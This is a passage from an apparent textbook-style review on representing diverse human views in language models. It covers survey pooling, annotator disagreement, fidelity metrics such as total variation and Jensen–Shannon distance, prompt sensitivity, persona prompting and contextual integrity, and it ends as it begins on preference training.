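where s is the typical sampling error in that result and d is how much such groups typically differ from the larger one. Suppose 25 respondents in South belong to a small religious community. Ten of them, or 40%, say that children should take in their parents, compared with 20% in South as a whole. The sampling error is about 10 points. If communities in South typically differ from the regional figure by about 10 points too, the weight is about a half, and the pooled estimate is 30%. With 400 respondents from the community, the weight would be about 94% and the estimate 39%.

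Pooling usually reduces the average error across many small groups, but it makes a group that really is unusual look more like everyone else. If 40% of the community really do say yes, pooling has removed half of what sets them apart. This flattens their views in the data before any model uses it. The result also depends on the choice of larger group. If the pollster pooled the community with people of the same religion in North, the estimate might go up instead of down. Wu and Bodhwani accept partial pooling for sparse groups as long as researchers state such assumptions.

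### Keeping disagreement among raters

Developers pay people to label texts, for example as insulting or harmless, and often settle disagreements by majority vote. In the perspectivist approach to annotation, they keep the different judgments as data and don't assume that every text has one correct label.

Suppose ten people judge the sentence "A good daughter takes her mother in", and three find it insulting. A majority vote labels the sentence "not insulting". A soft label keeps the proportion who found it insulting, 30%. A disaggregated record keeps each judgment with a code for the person who made it. If three of the ten also find a second sentence, about sons, insulting, both sentences get the same soft label. Only the disaggregated record can show whether the same three people objected both times, which might point to a shared outlook.

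*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) argues that voting can discard the judgments of the people who know most about a text. It connects voting with moderation systems that wrongly mark African American English as toxic or fail to recognize homophobic posts as hate speech. Averaging preserves some of a minority's judgment but still lets the majority dominate. Neither method can help if the pool of raters includes no one from the minority.

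Keeping every judgment has drawbacks. Several people have to rate the same text, which makes each text more expensive to rate. In Community Alignment, at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts. PRISM generally has one person per prompt, so differences between its raters are hard to separate from differences between their conversations. A careless mistake can also look like a minority view. Asking people the same question twice helps show which judgments are stable, and asking for reasons can show which rest on a misreading.

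Fazelpour and Fleisher add that not all disagreement is relevant, and that belonging to a marginalized group doesn't by itself give someone the insight that standpoint theorists associate with the group's position. So a developer can't satisfy the perspectivist approach just by adding one rater from each group. In Sorensen and colleagues' data, raters' judgments of toxic chatbot conversations fell into clusters that were spread almost evenly across the demographic groups. The clusters differed mainly in how much offensive language the raters tolerated.

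### Country, language and culture

Researchers often use someone's country or language as a substitute for their culture, because both are easy to record. Survey answers about values do differ by country. Agarwal and colleagues trained a classifier on people's answers to a whole values survey, and it identified which of five countries they came from 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But this result reflects each country's overall pattern of answers, and people in the same country can still disagree widely on any single question. Religious and linguistic communities also cross national borders.

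Evidence is mixed on how the language of a question affects a model's answers. When Durmus and colleagues asked the model their questions in Russian, its answers remained closer to opinion in the United States, Canada and some European countries than to opinion in Russia. They tested only one model, from 2023, and three languages other than English. Zhang and colleagues found that some models gave more traditional and security-minded replies in Hindi, and that replies in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned less strongly towards secular and self-expressive values than replies in English. Changing the language can therefore change the values in an answer without necessarily making the answer match the views of that language's speakers. Many languages also have speakers in several countries, so it may be unclear whose views the answer to a translated question should reflect.

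Translation also makes survey answers harder to compare. If people in two countries answer differently, they may disagree, or a word may be harsher in one language than in the other. Asking everyone in English avoids that problem but leaves out people who don't speak it, and those who do may be unusual in their own country. PRISM has this weakness, but it records people's country of birth, country of residence, religion and ethnicity separately, and lets them describe the last two in their own words.

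## Measuring whether a view has been represented faithfully

Fidelity is agreement between a model's version of a view and independent evidence from people who hold it. Researchers measure it by comparing the model's answers with a record of what people think. Each of the three aims needs its own measure, because an Overton answer is a set of views, a steerable answer follows a condition, and a distributional answer is a set of percentages.

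### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani give two scores for an answer that should contain the range of views on a question:

coverage = held views in the answer ÷ all views that people hold

validity = held views in the answer ÷ all views in the answer

Suppose interviewers in South find five views about taking in frail parents. A model lists four views, three of which are among the five. Its coverage is 3/5 = 0.6 and its validity is 3/4 = 0.75. Testers need both scores because a model could raise its coverage by listing every view it can generate, including views that nobody in South holds. They also need to remove duplicates. If the model reworded one of its three valid views and the tester counted it twice, validity would rise to 4/5 without the answer containing any new view.

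The difficult step is deciding whether two passages express the same view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoided it by asking people how well an answer represented them, but doing this for every new model is slow and expensive. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) has a second model act as a judge and predict the rating from 1 to 5 that each participant would have given. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, a benchmark that groups the opinions in crowd discussions and has a model decide which groups an answer expresses. Wu and Bodhwani want testers to check such judges against people, especially on views that the judge may be poor at recognizing. Otherwise the judge could miss a rare view for the same reason that the tested model left it out.

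### Distances between sets of percentages

For a distributional aim, the tester compares two lists of percentages. Total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move for the lists to match, is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Here P(y) and Q(y) are the shares of people, or of the model's answers, that choose answer y. A model that swaps North's percentages with South's still gets the combined total exactly right, so its distance there is 0. For North alone, the distance is

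½ × (|0.2 − 0.7| + |0.2 − 0.2| + |0.6 − 0.1|) = 0.5,

and for South it is also 0.5.

Many papers use Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. The tester averages the two distributions to get a midpoint, M, measures how far each distribution is from M, and averages the two results:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) × log₂(P(y) / M(y))

With base-2 logarithms, the result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. North and South are 0.25 apart, or 0.17 with natural logarithms. Some papers report the square root, which would be 0.50 with base-2 logarithms. Readers can therefore compare scores from different papers only if they know which version each paper used.

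Jensen–Shannon divergence penalizes a missing answer more heavily than total variation distance does. If the real answers for South are 20% yes, 20% "it depends" and 60% no, a model that gives 0%, 20% and 80% and another that gives 10%, 10% and 80% both have a total variation distance of 0.2. The divergence is 0.11 for the first model, which never answers yes, and 0.03 for the second. Either measure can still be small if the missing answer is rare, so testers should also list any real answer that the model never gives.

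Neither measure accounts for the order of the answers. If "it depends" lies between yes and no, moving 20% of South from no to "it depends" is a smaller mistake than moving them from no to yes. Wasserstein distance multiplies the share that moves by the number of steps it moves, which gives 0.2 for the first mistake and 0.4 for the second.

All of these measures treat one question at a time. Suppose 70% of people in North say yes to taking in parents, and only the other 30% want the state to build more care homes. A model that answers each question independently could match both percentages and still have 21% of its simulated people (0.7 × 0.3) say yes to both, when no real person does. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) warns of this problem, which matters to anyone who wants to know which opinions go together.

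### Steering gain and caricature

When a user asks for a group's view, the model's answers should move towards that group. Wu and Bodhwani measure this by comparing the model's answers before and after it receives the instruction:

steering gain = distance from the group before − distance from the group after

Suppose a model's default answers are 60% yes, 30% "it depends" and 10% no, a total variation distance of 0.5 from the real answers in South. When told to answer as people in South would, it gives 0%, 5% and 95%, which reduces the distance to 0.35. The instruction helped, with a gain of 0.15, but the new answers are a caricature in which nobody in South would take in a parent. They also exaggerate the difference between the regions, since they are 0.85 from the real answers in North, while the real answers in the two regions are only 0.5 apart. A model that answered 50%, 25% and 25%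 would have the same gain but would have moved too little toward South's answers.

*Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two failures with a ratio. It calculates each country's Jensen–Shannon divergence from the average of all the countries, then averages those divergences. It does this separately for the model and for real people, and divides the model's figure by the human one. A ratio below 100% means the model has flattened the differences between countries, and a ratio above 100% means it has exaggerated them.

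One study tested three kinds of prompt on four open models, using a values survey and a personality test. Prompts that named only the person's country exaggerated the differences between countries, with ratios of simulated to real differences from 184% to 501%. Detailed invented profiles had the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real answers in six of the eight comparisons, but their ratios were only 14% to 59%. Choosing the prompt with the lowest divergence would therefore usually have meant choosing the one that made countries most alike. The profiles for every country drew their traits from the same list, which may explain much of the flattening.

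An ordinary fidelity score can miss flattening because real countries often differ less from each other than a model differs from any of them. When Chae and colleagues moved each country's real answers a fifth of the way towards the average, 38% of the divergence between countries disappeared, but the added error was only 0.5% of a typical model's error. However, the model that swaps North and South would score 100% on the ratio, so testers still need the distance for each group.

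If the condition is a value, there may be no percentages to compare with. A tester can instead change the case, as with the mother who walked out, and check whether the answer changes as the value implies.

### What a score is worth

A distance of 0.23 is hard to interpret on its own. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* provides several reference points, averaged over its questions and groups. An even split across the options scored 0.363, and putting all the probability on the most common real answer scored about 0.71. Thirty answers drawn at random from the true distribution scored 0.115, so even a perfect model would show some error if it gave only 30 answers. On two of the three datasets, crowd workers also estimated other groups' opinions. They scored 0.250, against 0.204 for GPT-4, but people are known to be poor at guessing what their political opponents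 think.

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, translate a model's error into a number of interviews. For a random sample of n people, the expected squared error is V/n, where V is the sum of p × (1 − p) over the answers and p is the share of people who choose each one. If a model's squared error is G, it is worth

r = V / G

respondents. For South, V is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.56. The caricature of South has a squared error of 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.1225 = 0.185, so on this question it is worth about three randomly chosen people. The default answers were worth 1.3.

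Bang and colleagues average V and G over many questions. On 961 questions from older surveys, the 16 models they tested were worth between 6 and 23 respondents, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 23 and GPT-6 Astra at 21. Predicting an even split was worth 4. On 250 questions from polls taken mostly in the United States and Western Europe after the models were trained, the range was 7 to 49. But the average is a poor guide to any single question, because a tenth of the questions produced half of the best model's squared error.

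Asking several models and checking whether they agree doesn't solve the problem. The best combination of all 16 models was as informative as 25 respondents, barely more than the best model alone. When the best model was off by more than five percentage points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

### How the way of asking changes the result

All these measures depend on knowing the model's answer, which can vary widely with how the tester obtains it. A tester can get percentages from a model by reading the probabilities of the tokens for each option, by collecting many answers, or by asking for the percentages directly. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, GPT-4's distance from real opinion was 0.550 by token probabilities, which was worse than an even split. The distance was 0.278 when GPT-4 wrote out a sequence of 30 answers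 and 0.229 when it stated percentages.

Ignorance of public opinion can't be the whole explanation, because in the same paper the token probabilities were also far off when the prompt gave a biased coin's chance of landing heads. *SimBench* (2025) also found that stated percentages beat token probabilities for every post-trained model it tested. One possible reason is that, as *Survey Response Generation* (2025) notes, a model may begin its reply with words such as "My answer is", so the first token may not show which option it will choose.

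A pollster who plans to use simulated people one by one has to test the simulated answers, even if the stated percentages are accurate.

The format of a question also affects a model's answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models of the time 180 opinion questions. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for the option's number instead of its text, often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the scale moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20.

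*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) studied how wording and forced choice affect models' answers to the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions and no neutral option. Without an instruction to choose, all ten models often failed to pick an option, and some never picked one. In a sample of these replies, 95% included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63% gave arguments for both sides. The researchers then tried increasingly forceful instructions, up to a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. Some models complied more often with the more forceful instructions, and others less often.

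Small changes in wording also had large effects. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition, shifted its position on the political compass by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. When Röttger and colleagues asked for free text, such as a blog post with a clear stance, GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model gave the opposite of their multiple-choice answers on about a third of the propositions. All of these changes were from agreement to disagreement, so the multiple-choice format may have encouraged agreement.

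An earlier study concluded that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking when they made the model choose, but when they added a "no preference" option, the model picked it in every comparison. This undermines the claim of a deep bias but doesn't prove that the model is impartial, because it may have learned to avoid such comparisons whenever it can.

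### How reliable opinion surveys of models are

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) compare this instability with the differences that researchers want to measure:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across rewordings) ÷ spread between models

One study put ten questions about values to 12 models and calculated the ratio of how much a model's answers vary with the method to how much the models differ from one another. The ratio was above 1, meaning that the method made more difference than the choice of model, in 49 of the 117 cases that could be scored. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, about as far as some countries lie from each other. The ratio can be high simply because the models agree, but the shift on the map doesn't depend on their agreement, and it is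 large enough to make an exact position hard to trust.

Other results are more reassuring. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 43 models to vote on bills, decide court cases and answer survey questions. The answers were highly consistent across repeated prompts and mostly consistent when the options were shuffled. The second result is better evidence of stability, because the researchers had set the models to vary as little as possible, which makes answers to a repeated prompt likely to match. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), rewording sometimes changed smaller models' votes on individual motions, but the overall political pattern stayed the same.

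The two sets of findings are fairly consistent. Röttger and colleagues' two models stayed in the economically left-wing, socially libertarian quarter of the compass under every rewording they tried. Every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place was on the side of the map that stresses self-expression. A model's broad leaning is therefore more reliable than its exact position, which is probably more reliable than any single answer. Even a broad leaning can mislead. Aldahoul and colleagues found that models with moderate overall scores often combined strongly liberal positions on some topics with strongly conservative ones on others.

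*Clash of Languages* (2026) had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages and found that the language of the prompt affected the responses more than the choice of model did. The effect depended on the topic, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount for each language. But 88% of the variation was between responses from the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, mostly because of how the prompt was phrased.

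Newer models may be less sensitive to rewording, at least when they estimate other people's opinions. Bang and colleagues found that rewording their requests made little difference to how many respondents a model's estimates were equivalent to. But they asked models to estimate percentages in a named population, a task with a right answer, while Röttger and colleagues asked models for their own opinions. Stability on the first task doesn't guarantee stability on the second.

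Real people's answers change with the wording of a question, so a faithful simulation of the public should change its answers in the same way. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* cites a test of nine models that did not reliably do so.

Finally, a model's answers can be consistent and still predict its behavior poorly. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which the values models expressed when questioned were only weakly related to their behavior in situations involving those values.

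### A checklist of controls

- Name the aim, the reference population and the measure before running the test, and fix the prompts in advance. Otherwise a tester can try several formats and report the most flattering one.
- Test the model in the form in which people will use it, and limit the claim to that use. If it will write essays, score essays.
- Ask each question in several ways. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) used between 6 and 20 versions of each survey question, after finding that even a capital letter in "God" could change the answers. Keep the survey's own wording among them, since that is what people answered.
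- Reverse the order of the options in half of the runs.
- Report refusals separately. One model that Nguyen and Ahmad tested refused a question about abortion under all 30 prompts, and counting those refusals as identical answers would have made it look perfectly stable.
- Compare the model with cheap alternatives. In the tests by Bang and colleagues, another population's real answer to the same question was worth 10 respondents, more than any of the five open models.
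- Use questions whose results came out after the model's training. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from a famous American survey but no more than 79 on any of the other older surveys, which suggests that it had memorized some of the results.
- Score every group separately and give the number of people behind each figure. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that a model predicted moderates best and did worse towards both political extremes, which an average would hide.
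- Include questions on which the groups agree. If 80% of people in both North and South want the state to pay for home nurses, a model that answers as South should stay near 80%. If it drops to 40%, it has invented a disagreement, even if it gets the question about taking in parents exactly right.

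## Giving a model a perspective through its context

A developer can get a model to answer as people in a particular region would by changing its context instead of retraining it, which takes little effort and is easy to reverse. Users also change a model's perspective without meaning to, through the language they write in or the kind of text they ask for.

### Instructions, examples, format and language

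A model has learned to continue letters, sermons, forum posts and computer code, each in its own style, and the context affects which style it follows.

An instruction such as "Answer as someone from South would" names the perspective. Examples can induce one without naming anyone. If the context contains five questions about family duty, each followed by Ruth's answer, the model becomes more likely to answer a sixth as Ruth would. The format of the context matters because people write for different readers in a questionnaire, a blog post and a computer program. Language matters too, since people writing about marriage in Hindi may assume different things from people writing about it in English.

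Changing the prompt's language is a less dependable way to give a model a cultural perspective than naming the country. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave three models ten personal dilemmas, such as whether an eldest child should move abroad, and varied the language and the user's stated country separately. Naming the country generally had the larger effect. When the prompt already named the country, switching to the local language made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice slightly more group-oriented and Gemini 2.5 Flash's slightly more individualist, and had no clear effect on GPT-5.4's. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) also found a gap between naming a culture in English and using its language, especially in smaller models. The paper also examines whether naming the culture makes answers more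 homogeneous and stereotyped.

### Models as superpositions of perspectives

Some early research on chatbots' values used psychologists' questionnaires, and researchers often interpreted the results as they would a person's. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) rejected this comparison and proposed that a model is a "superposition of perspectives", meaning that it can simulate the behavior that goes with many perspectives, and a prompt brings out one of them. They use "perspective" more loosely than Camp does, for any context from which a model has to simulate behavior. An automatically generated log file has a perspective in this sense, though it has no character behind it.

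Kovač and colleagues also claim that nobody can use a model without inducing a perspective. Every prompt has a language and a format, and the model learned from texts that people wrote from different points of view. Training on human ratings doesn't remove this variety, because the raters have different backgrounds too. The conclusion follows almost by definition if any context counts as a perspective. The more interesting claim, which experiments can test, is that contexts that seem unrelated to values can change the values a model expresses.

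The word "superposition" comes from quantum mechanics, in which measuring a particle in a superposition of states yields a single state. In the analogy, the prompt plays the part of the measurement. This is misleading in three ways:

- A prompt doesn't always settle the answer. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) put the same questions to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times each, at a setting that allowed little randomness. On a task of predicting emojis, over half the questions got inconsistent answers, although both models were highly consistent in mathematics. Emoji choice is a weak test of values, but it does show that a fixed prompt can leave several answers open.
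- A measurement changes the particle, and an immediate second measurement gives the same result. A prompt leaves the model's weights as they were, so the next conversation can start from a different perspective.
- A physicist can't choose which of the possible results a measurement will give, whereas a user can choose a prompt in order to get a particular perspective.

Ordinary probability gives a simpler picture:

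P(answer | context) = Σ P(perspective | context) × P(answer | perspective)

Suppose a context makes North and South equally likely as the source of an answer, and the chance of a "yes" to taking in frail parents is 70% for North and 20% for South. The model's overall chance of answering "yes" is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 45%. If the user mentions a village in South and this raises the probability of South to 90%, the chance of "yes" falls to 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 25%. The formula describes a pattern in the answers, which can hold even if the network doesn't store North and South as separate parts.

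### Shifts caused by irrelevant context

Kovač and colleagues used three questionnaires to test whether unrelated context affects the values a model expresses. One scores ten personal values (such as tradition and power), another six cultural dimensions (such as individualism), and the third five personality traits. They asked each question separately, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones, and ran each questionnaire with 50 random orders of the answer options.

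The main experiments used a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023. In one, the questions followed a short conversation about chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke. In another, the questions were formatted as chat, a configuration file, LaTeX, Python or C++. In the third, they followed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a kind of music, such as jazz, gospel or heavy metal.

The conversations and the formats each produced statistically significant shifts in all ten personal values and all six cultural dimensions. For example, a conversation about jokes raised the score for indulgence compared with one about grammar, and the C++ format lowered the score for benevolence compared with the chat format. The music paragraphs significantly shifted nine of the personal values and four of the cultural dimensions. Kovač and colleagues call this the unexpected perspective shift effect.

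With 50 runs per context, even a small shift could be statistically significant, so the size of a shift matters more than its significance. The shifts were often much larger than those psychologists have found in people over eight years of early adulthood. But the experiment used only one paragraph for each kind of music, so it shows that irrelevant text affected the answers, not that jazz as a subject has any particular effect on a model's values.

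### The controllability score

Kovač and colleagues also measured how well a model responds when someone changes its perspective deliberately. They told models to attach great importance to certain values or to have certain traits, gave them the questionnaires and put the results on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is

controllability = mean on the targeted dimensions − mean on the other dimensions.

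If a model told to value power and achievement averages 0.80 on those two values and 0.35 on the other eight, its controllability for that perspective is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. The model's overall score is the average over all the perspectives tested. A model that did not follow the instruction could still score well on one perspective if its answers favored those values anyway, but averaging would remove much of that advantage.

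GPT-3.5 scored highest on personal values, at 0.68, and GPT-4 scored 0.52. Several older or smaller models scored close to zero. No method was best in every case. The results depended on the model, the questionnaire, whether the prompt said "you are a person" or described the person in the third person, and whether that text appeared in the developer's instructions or the user's message.

A high score shows that a model responds to instructions, but not that it represents people accurately. Suppose real people who prize power and achievement average 0.80 on those values and 0.60 on the others. The difference is only 0.20, so a model with a score of 0.45 has exaggerated it. A model that gave the targeted values 1 and all others 0 would get a perfect score, even though it exaggerated the difference far more.

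### Whether recent models still shift

More recent models still express different values in different contexts, at least when the context changes the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between countries on questions such as which has "better vibes". The models made each choice while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task.

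They compared each pair of contexts on each question, and the models' choices differed significantly in 37% of comparisons. The figure was 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most sensitive of the five models, and 25% for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest. In a separate check on a larger Llama model, rewording the prompt made a significant difference in 10% of comparisons. Changing the randomness setting did so in 5%, about as often as expected by chance.

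When the models ranked 50 outcomes, from saving lives to gaining money, their overall rankings were similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. The relative values of the outcomes varied more. For the median pair, the ratio between the two values was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in that region when the task was a school essay. With no stated task, it did not do so for any region.

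When no task was stated, all five models shifted towards favoring richer countries, compared with their own averages across the contexts. This supports the claim that even a question that appears to have no context provides one.

The evidence for shifts between tasks is much stronger than the evidence that irrelevant text, such as an article about jazz, still changes a recent model's values as it did with GPT-3.5. These results don't show that it does, and Trhlik and colleagues cite work by Mazeika and colleagues in which models' preferences remained coherent after the researchers added unrelated text. Even for the shifts between tasks, a person might also express different views in a Reddit post and a school essay, and Trhlik and colleagues did not separate a change in preferences from a change in what the model infers the user wants.

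*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) tested ten models and found that they readily changed their expressed priorities to suit a task, but that some values were hard to redirect. The models also expressed more idealistic values in the abstract than in concrete conflicts, so anyone who wants to know how a model will weigh care against cost should test it on actual cases.

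### Labels, biographies, values and real answers

A user can describe Ruth in several ways to get a model to answer as she would, but each description leaves something for the model to infer.

| What the prompt contains | Example | What the model has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Group label | A woman from North | Nearly all her views |
| Biography | A retired teacher who raised three children | Which facts matter to the question |
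| Statement of values | Children owe their parents for past care | How she applies this to a new case |
| Real answers | Her replies to earlier questions | Her reasons |

A label can help, but not reliably. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measured the distance between models' answers and national scores on the six cultural dimensions that Kovač and colleagues used. Telling the models which country to represent reduced the total distance by 22% for India but increased it by 14% for France. Seven of the eight models improved overall, but Llama 3.1 got worse.

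Labels are most likely to produce stereotypes when they are explicit and the task is open-ended. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open models write self-descriptions as members of 15 groups. Descriptions of Black people often mentioned resilience, and those of Middle Eastern people often mentioned faith. Non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas generally had the least varied descriptions. When the prompt was phrased as "Think of a Hispanic woman", one model wrote 98.8% of the Hispanic self-descriptions in a language other than English, although every prompt was in English.

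Suggesting the group through a name, such as "Ms. Hernandez", reduced the stereotypes. So did presenting the description as an interview in which the person has already answered a question about their identity. With explicit labels, the interview format also reduced the best model's distance from real survey opinions from 0.14 to 0.12. Names did not reduce that distance, so less stereotyped prose didn't necessarily mean more accurate opinions. Names also carry unintended associations. For example, some surnames common among Black Americans led models to describe people living in France.

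The same problem affects tests of how models treat different users. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared names, explicit statements and earlier conversations as ways to indicate a user's age, gender or ethnicity. The average answers were similar across these cues, but the differences between groups varied, and explicit statements produced stronger bias. A test that uses the statement "I am a woman" may therefore find a gap between groups that would be smaller or absent in an ordinary conversation.

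A biography gives the model more information, but its value depends on where the details come from. Chae and colleagues found that invented profiles greatly reduced the differences between countries. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) instead had a model write biographies from records of real people's behavior. In pilot tests, a free-form biography worked better than one written with the target survey in mind or built from answers to survey-style questions. Adding the person's true demographic details didn't improve it. The best results came from selecting biographies that clearly indicated the group to be simulated.

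In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) found that models usually predicted survey answers with smaller errors when given short descriptions of people's values than when given the name of their country or a list of demographic facts. They based the descriptions on real people's answers to questions about religion, authority and similar subjects, then had models predict other answers from the same survey. Across ten countries, the gains were largest in those that models otherwise predicted badly, such as Ghana. The descriptions also led to smaller errors than giving the model the survey answers themselves as examples. However, the method needs survey data from the population, and the test covered only one survey.

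The simulated answers were still less varied than real ones. Raising the model's randomness setting, or temperature, spreads the answers out but also changes their average. Abels and colleagues correct for this with the formula

new share ∝ p^(1/T) × e^(βr),

where p is the model's original share for an answer, r is that answer's position on the scale, and a temperature T above 1 spreads the answers out. They choose β to keep the average unchanged. Suppose yes, "it depends" and no count as 1, 2 and 3, and a model gives South 2%, 56% and 42%. The average is 2.40, which is correct, but there are far too few yes answers. With T = 4 alone, the shares become 18%, 42% and 39%, and the average falls to 2.21. With the correction they become 11%, 38% and 51%, and the average returns to 2.40. The total variation distance from the real answers falls from 0.36 to 0.18.

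Real answers can improve a prediction further if the model receives the relevant ones. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used records from a long-running Dutch survey to predict what 500 people would say later. These are the results for GPT-5.4, where a distance of 0 would be a perfect match with the whole group's answers:

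| What the model received about each person | Individual answers it got right | Distance from the group's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background and a written profile | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| The same, plus relevant past answers | 53.1% | 0.306 |

The group results improved much more than the individual ones. Part of the group improvement may come just from varying the prompts, because without personal information the model received the same prompt 500 times. Even with the most detailed prompts, the model did poorly on rare answers and failed to reproduce which kinds of people gave similar sets of answers.

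Jia and colleagues found real answers more useful than Abels and colleagues did, perhaps because Jia's team selected past answers related to each new question and supplied them alongside a profile. A sensible default is therefore to describe a person's values in words and add their most relevant answers. When only a group label is available, the interview format seems safer than directly telling the model to be a member of the group.

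### Inferring the social setting

Sometimes the right response depends on the setting and people's roles in it. If a patient's doctor at the clinic asks what a scan showed, an assistant should probably answer, but it shouldn't tell the patient's neighbor. *MedPriv-Bench* (2026) bases its test of medical privacy on what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity, the idea that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits the setting.

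*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) tests models on two conditions for sharing information: the setting must call for it, and the person asking must have a legitimate role in that setting. One of its cases involves someone whose role is legitimate in a different setting. If the doctor asked about the scan while organizing a choir trip, her profession wouldn't entitle her to an answer. Wu and Bodhwani similarly argue that evaluators of role-based simulations shouldn't treat a role as just another demographic group, because it may reflect someone's responsibilities in a situation rather than a lasting preference.

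Models can predict many everyday norms well within one country. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked Americans how appropriate 37 behaviors were in 15 situations, including a class, a church and a job interview. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any of the 555 participants' own ratings were. The comparison favored the model because it had to predict the average, while the participants gave their own judgments. The model also made some large errors. On a scale from 0 to 9, people rated reading in class 7.89 on average, and the model estimated 5.29.

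Models seem to be less accurate at predicting how people respond when someone breaks a norm. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that models predicted more punishment and intervention than people reported, and showed a weaker preference for restraint than people did. A model could therefore correctly identify a remark as rude but wrongly predict how a classroom or a family would react to it.

The results are much weaker across countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with ratings of 150 scenarios in 90 societies. On average, the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size. They were also poor at identifying which societies found a behavior more acceptable, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They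 did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this may be because people write more explicitly about cultural differences in behavior that some consider vulgar.

Asking in the local language helped only modestly. None of the models reproduced the difference between the answers from Algeria and Saudi Arabia, which had used the same Arabic questionnaire, whether prompted in English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the US estimates were second closest. These answers were not especially close to Americans' actual survey answers.

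Models show a similar weakness when they give advice. Jeripity Venkata found that their advice was more individualist than survey answers from the user's country would suggest, especially for Nigeria. Japan was the exception, with advice that was more group-oriented than the survey answers, which the paper attributes to outdated stereotypes. The exact gaps are uncertain because two other models scored the advice, and the study sometimes compared advice on a whole dilemma with answers to a single survey question. For example, it compared advice on arranged marriage with attitudes to divorce.

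A model can recognize a user's background and still fail to take it into account when answering. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026), the best models identified the background about 80% of the time from one indirect cue and almost always from several, yet they often failed to use the appropriate units. Stating the background explicitly narrowed the gap between recognizing it and using it for all but one family of models. A user who needs local units is therefore safer asking for them, even if the conversation has made her country obvious.

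Conversations with several people are harder still, because the model has to keep track of who said what and in which role. *CL-bench Life* (2026) tested models on material such as group chats and meeting transcripts and found that confusion about roles was the most common error in understanding the social context. In a family's discussion of elder care, a model might summarize every opinion correctly but attribute Ruth's objection to Daniel.

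## Training a model to keep differences of view

Training changes the weights used in every conversation, whereas a prompt affects only one. If training makes a minority view very improbable, prompts may no longer reliably produce it. The usual way of training an assistant on people's preferences can do this even when the raters come from every group and answer honestly.

### How preference training loses the minority

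Developers usually train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has two steps. They first fit a reward model, a program that scores replies, to raters' choices between pairs of replies. Then they adjust the assistant so that its replies earn higher scores.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a reply with a higher reward, r, is more likely to win a comparison:

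P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

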